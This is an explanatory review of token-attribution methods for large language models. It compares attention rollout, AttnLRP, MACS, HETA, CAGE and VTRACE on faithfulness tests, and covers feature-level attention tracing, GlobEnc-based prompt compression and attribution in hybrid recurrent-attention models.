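An attention head multiplies weights by value vectors, and AttnLRP divides the credit for the result equally between them. The credit for the weights passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A word can therefore receive credit for directing attention to another word, a kind of credit that GlobEnc and DecompX cannot assign. AttnLRP also covers the feed-forward networks and the output layer.

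### Finding the answer in a passage

Lan and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions about short passages that contained the answer. They measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens in the passage, on a scale where 1 means the answer's tokens ranked above all others.

They also hid up to 20% of the passage's tokens from the attention heads, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens. The last column shows how much more the model's output changed when they started with the highest-ranked tokens, measured by overlap with the original wording. AtMan, in the third row, changes the attention scores for each token and records the effect on the output.

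| Method | Ranking of the answer's tokens | Effect of hiding top-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout was barely better than random at finding the answer. It was clearly better than random in the hiding test, but scored only about a quarter as high as MACS and AttnLRP.

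The hiding test is better evidence of faithfulness than the answer ranking, which assumes that the model took its answer from the passage, although Llama may have already known some answers. The ranking figures are also inflated, because Lan and colleagues calculated a score at every generation step and kept the best one for each question. A user would need to know the answer already to pick that step. AtMan didn't have this advantage, since it gives one set of scores for the whole output.

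MACS did surprisingly well, given that it ignores value vectors and treats each position as if it still represented its original word. Rollout was designed to correct the second error. Taking the maximum over heads explains little of the difference, since MACS still scored 0.570 when it averaged the heads, as standard rollout does. Most of the gain probably comes from ignoring indirect paths. This fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found, that BERT's layers mix tokens much less than rollout assumes. If most of a word's information stays at its own position, following only the direct link causes less error than overestimating the mixing.

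MACS also used less memory than AttnLRP and Rollout. On 70 news articles, generating a summary took 16.1 GB of memory on average without any explanation, 18.0 GB with MACS and 24.1 GB with AttnLRP. Rollout took 42.6 GB on the articles it could process and ran out of memory on longer ones.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) also report poor results for rollout in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They put an unrelated story before a science passage, asked a question about the passage and measured how much more credit each method gave to the evidence than to the story. Rollout came last of ten methods on all four models, scoring between −0.39 and −0.52. Their own method, HETA, scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

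These scores are hard to trust because five of the ten methods scored above 1, which should be impossible since the credit for each text is supposed to add up to 1. HETA also multiplies a form of rollout by the lengths of the value vectors and by measures of how sensitive the output is to each token. The researchers found that removing the rollout factor made HETA worse, so rollout may contain useful information even if it ranks words poorly by itself.

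### Moving attention towards function words

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya reported an experiment that changed attention weights directly to test whether the weights affect what a model writes. Comparing explanation methods does not show this. They studied articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers believe help a model carry context forward.

Their earlier experiments gave some support to this idea. At 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions with line breaks lowered the probability of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries also harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. If function words help because the model attends to them, more attention to them should help further.

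To test this, the researchers added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With $\delta = 2$, average attention to function words five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, relative increases of 16% and 24%.

| Model | Effect of more attention to function words |
|---|---|
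| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5.0 percentage points, from only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10 to 30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention weights mostly describe the computation rather than drive it. They argue that function words matter because of the information in their hidden states. Inserting a comma helps because it gives the model another position for computation, but increasing attention to an existing comma does not help.

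The experiment does not show that the attention weights hardly matter. Training has already adjusted them to predict text well, so changing them may not improve the predictions even if the model depends on them heavily. Showing that they hardly matter would require evidence that large changes to them leave the output almost the same, as Jain and Wallace showed for recurrent classifiers.

The measurements also have problems. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight relative to unboosted tokens by about 7.4. The average increase was only 16% to 24%, which would require function words to have already had roughly 80% of the attention. That is unlikely in a model with a strong sink. The researchers also checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the results concern longer distances. They report the effects as "degradation", but their formula for it concerns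 attention weights, so it is unclear how directly the results measure predictions.

A separate test, which measured behaviour more clearly, required the models to recall a name from one of four similar facts, with other text in between. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first among the four in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model that kept more attention also had better recall. This seems to contradict Dangal and Shakya's claim that the result is the opposite of what one would predict from attention.

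The results within each model support them more. As attention fell, LLaMA's success rate rose from 35.5% at 10 tokens to 58.5% at 80, and OPT's rose from 36.0% to 84.0%. However, the distance between the competing facts also grew, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

### Tracing an answer through written steps

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the final answer may depend more on a step the model has just written than on the question. Explanations that attribute the answer only to the prompt can miss this. Walker and Ewetz found that existing methods typically score each generated token separately, discard any credit assigned to earlier generated tokens, and add up the rest.

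Consider a word problem with two sentences: "Anna has three boxes of four pens" and "She gives away two pens". The model first writes that Anna has 12 pens, then answers that she has 10 left. Suppose an explanation method gives these scores:

| Generated sentence | Credit to the first sentence | Credit to the second sentence | Credit to the intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna has 12 pens" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
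| "She has 10 left" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The intermediate step came mostly from the first sentence, so that sentence should get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the credit for the answer. The second sentence should get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If we discard the credit for the intermediate step, the answer seems to depend only on the second sentence.

The method that Walker and Ewetz propose, CAGE, does this for every generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales each row to sum to 1 and treats the resulting matrix $A$ as a graph of influence. The total influence along all paths is

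$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The calculation resembles rollout, but the paths run through sentences the model has written instead of through its layers. It works with any method that produces the initial scores.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five such methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. One test used arithmetic problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." They counted how many relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. They also removed prompt sentences in ranked order and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on these problems.

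| Source of the initial scores | Relevant sentences covered, direct and with CAGE (higher is better) | Deletion score, direct and with CAGE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.262, 0.437 | 0.285, 0.221 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160, 0.151 | 0.429, 0.412 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.148, 0.153 | 0.429, 0.409 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons across the four models. It also improved every reported deletion score, by 16% on average for the arithmetic problems and 11% for the larger models on two other datasets. However, the gains were much larger for some sources of scores than for others, and tracing the steps doesn't correct poor initial scores.

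The coverage test is also somewhat artificial, because it assumes that every relevant sentence should get a similar share and because the padding is easy to recognize. The deletion results are therefore more convincing.

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation. CAGE assigns all the credit for a generated sentence to earlier text. If a model answers "Paris" from memory, CAGE still divides the full credit among the words of the question. It also cannot show that a sentence counted against an answer, because it removes negative scores.

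### Images, text and indirect paths

In September 2026, Yuan, Wang and colleagues tested rollout on models that reason about images. Their paper, *Tracing the Evidence*, introduced a method called VTRACE and compared it with seven others on six sets of visual questions. They kept each model response fixed, removed or restored parts of the input in ranked order, and measured how likely the response remained.

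VTRACE starts from weighted value vectors, as GlobEnc does, but measures how far each one points in the direction of the whole attention update. It then adds up all paths through intermediate tokens, much as CAGE does. To make image and text scores comparable, it rescales them according to how much the response depends on the image and the text as a whole.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two of the benchmarks, MMMU (university-level questions) and MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams). The first figure in each cell is for restoring tokens (higher is better), and the second is for removing them (lower is better). FlashTrace also follows influence through generated tokens, but only for a limited number of steps.

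| Method | MMMU, image only | MMMU, image and text | MathVerse, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.564, 0.480 | 0.589, 0.216 | 0.495, 0.314 |
| Rollout | 0.627, 0.444 | 0.604, 0.241 | 0.513, 0.342 |
| AttnLRP | 0.612, 0.419 | 0.615, 0.191 | 0.547, 0.274 |
| FlashTrace | 0.618, 0.417 | 0.629, 0.178 | 0.568, 0.241 |
| VTRACE | 0.665, 0.379 | 0.660, 0.159 | 0.606, 0.187 |

Rollout did much better here than in the test on written passages. When Yuan and colleagues restored image patches, it came second to VTRACE on MMMU and on a harder version of MMMU. But it was among the weaker methods when they removed tokens, and it came last of eight on MathVerse when they removed image and text tokens together. A method can evidently identify enough evidence to restore a response while missing other evidence that would also support it.

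Rollout also beat HETA in all 12 image-only comparisons, although Pramanik and colleagues had reported that HETA was far better. The models and tests differed, but the reversal is another reason to be cautious about the earlier result.

Without indirect paths, VTRACE's average score for restoring image and text fell from 0.610 to 0.470. In one example, the model's response depended on a police officer's cap. Direct scores ranked the relevant image patch 164th of 176, the strongest single path ranked it 51st, and all paths together ranked it second.

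This is compatible with the success of MACS, which improved on rollout by ignoring indirect paths, because the paths are of different kinds. Rollout follows paths through the layers, where it can only estimate how much each position mixes with others. VTRACE and CAGE follow paths through tokens the model has already generated, and later tokens can depend on those directly.

### Why a head attends to a word

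All of these methods are meant to identify which parts of the input influenced the output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed a different question, why a head attended to a particular word, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their earlier method for tracing a model's computation had taken the attention weights as given, as GlobEnc and DecompX do.

The newer method describes each internal vector as a sum of features, which are directions that tend to correspond to something recognizable, such as a name or a false statement. The score between two positions is the product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for every pair of features:

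$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, M_{ab}$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$, and $M_{ab}$ is a number that depends on the head's learned matrices. If a term is large, its pair of features caused the head to connect the two positions.

Suppose a text mentions "Dr Patel" and later contains "Dr" again. A head that helps the model repeat the name may attend from the second "Dr" to "Patel". The largest term might pair a feature for "this word is Dr" at the second "Dr" with one for "the previous word was Dr" at "Patel". This would explain why the head attended to "Patel" and not another name.

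Such an explanation does not show how much "Patel" affected the next word. That effect also depends on the value vector and the rest of the network. With an attention sink, for example, researchers could fully explain why a head puts 95% of its weight on the first token, even though the token contributes almost nothing. For the hostile film review, they would need one analysis to explain why the model attended to "waste" and another to find out whether the word affected the output.

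The decomposition leaves part of the attention score unexplained because features only approximate each vector. It covers only the score before the softmax, while the final weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

### GlobEnc scores as a filter for prompts

The best-documented use of GlobEnc with large language models is FrugalPrompt, which shortens prompts rather than explaining the models. It removes low-scoring tokens from a prompt before a larger model receives it. Raiyan and colleagues tested it with GlobEnc and DecompX scores, and also tried keeping random tokens or those with the lowest scores. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of OpenAI's o3-mini in classifying the sentiment of texts with 80%, 60% and 50% of their tokens left.

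| Tokens kept | Ranked by GlobEnc | Ranked by DecompX |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 95.6, 94.1, 93.2 | 84.2, 72.7, 64.1 |
| Random | 95.1, 89.3, 88.6 | 94.2, 90.1, 89.3 |
| Lowest-scoring | 91.4, 76.0, 62.6 | 85.7, 75.5, 69.6 |

GlobEnc's ranking is useful here, especially when only half the tokens are kept. When 80% are kept, the three selections are harder to compare because the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring selections share at least 60% of the text.

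The ranking also helped on mathematical problems, though removing tokens reduced accuracy much more there. With the full prompt, o3-mini solved 96.1%. With 80% of the tokens, it solved 72.4% when they were the ones with the highest GlobEnc scores, 37.3% when they were random and 4.0% when they had the lowest scores.

DecompX did worse than random selection on sentiment, and its highest-scoring tokens were less useful than its lowest-scoring ones. Yet in the deletion tests on BERT, DecompX was far more faithful than GlobEnc. One possible reason for the poor sentiment result is that DecompX gives signed scores. A ranking of the words that support one class may discard the words that support the other, leaving o3-mini with a one-sided text. DecompX did better than GlobEnc on mathematical problems, where 85.0% were solved with 80% of the tokens.

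Like the Llama-3 results, these figures measure how useful a ranking is but don't show how faithful it is to BERT. A score that just favoured rare or emotional words might also do well. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether BERT's scores match the harm that deletion causes in the larger models.

### Models with few attention layers

Some newer language models have attention weights in only a minority of their layers. The other layers are recurrent and keep a fixed-size summary of the text, which they update with each token. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied several of these hybrid models in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, including Qwen3.5, which has three recurrent layers for every ordinary attention layer.

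The researchers found that attention layers in hybrid models put more of their weight on recent tokens than those in ordinary models do. They measured this with raw attention weights, and cited GlobEnc and DecompX only to acknowledge that such weights may not be faithful. One of the researchers, Mohsen Fayyaz, had helped develop both methods. The pattern held across models and languages, so it reliably describes where attention goes, but it doesn't show which tokens influenced the output.

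Hybrid models also pose a new problem for rollout and GlobEnc, which both need a matrix for every layer. Leaving out the recurrent layers would ignore most of the places where tokens mix. Researchers can rewrite some recurrent layers as matrices of contributions from earlier tokens, but Bandarkar and colleagues considered it unreliable to compare these matrices with ordinary attention.
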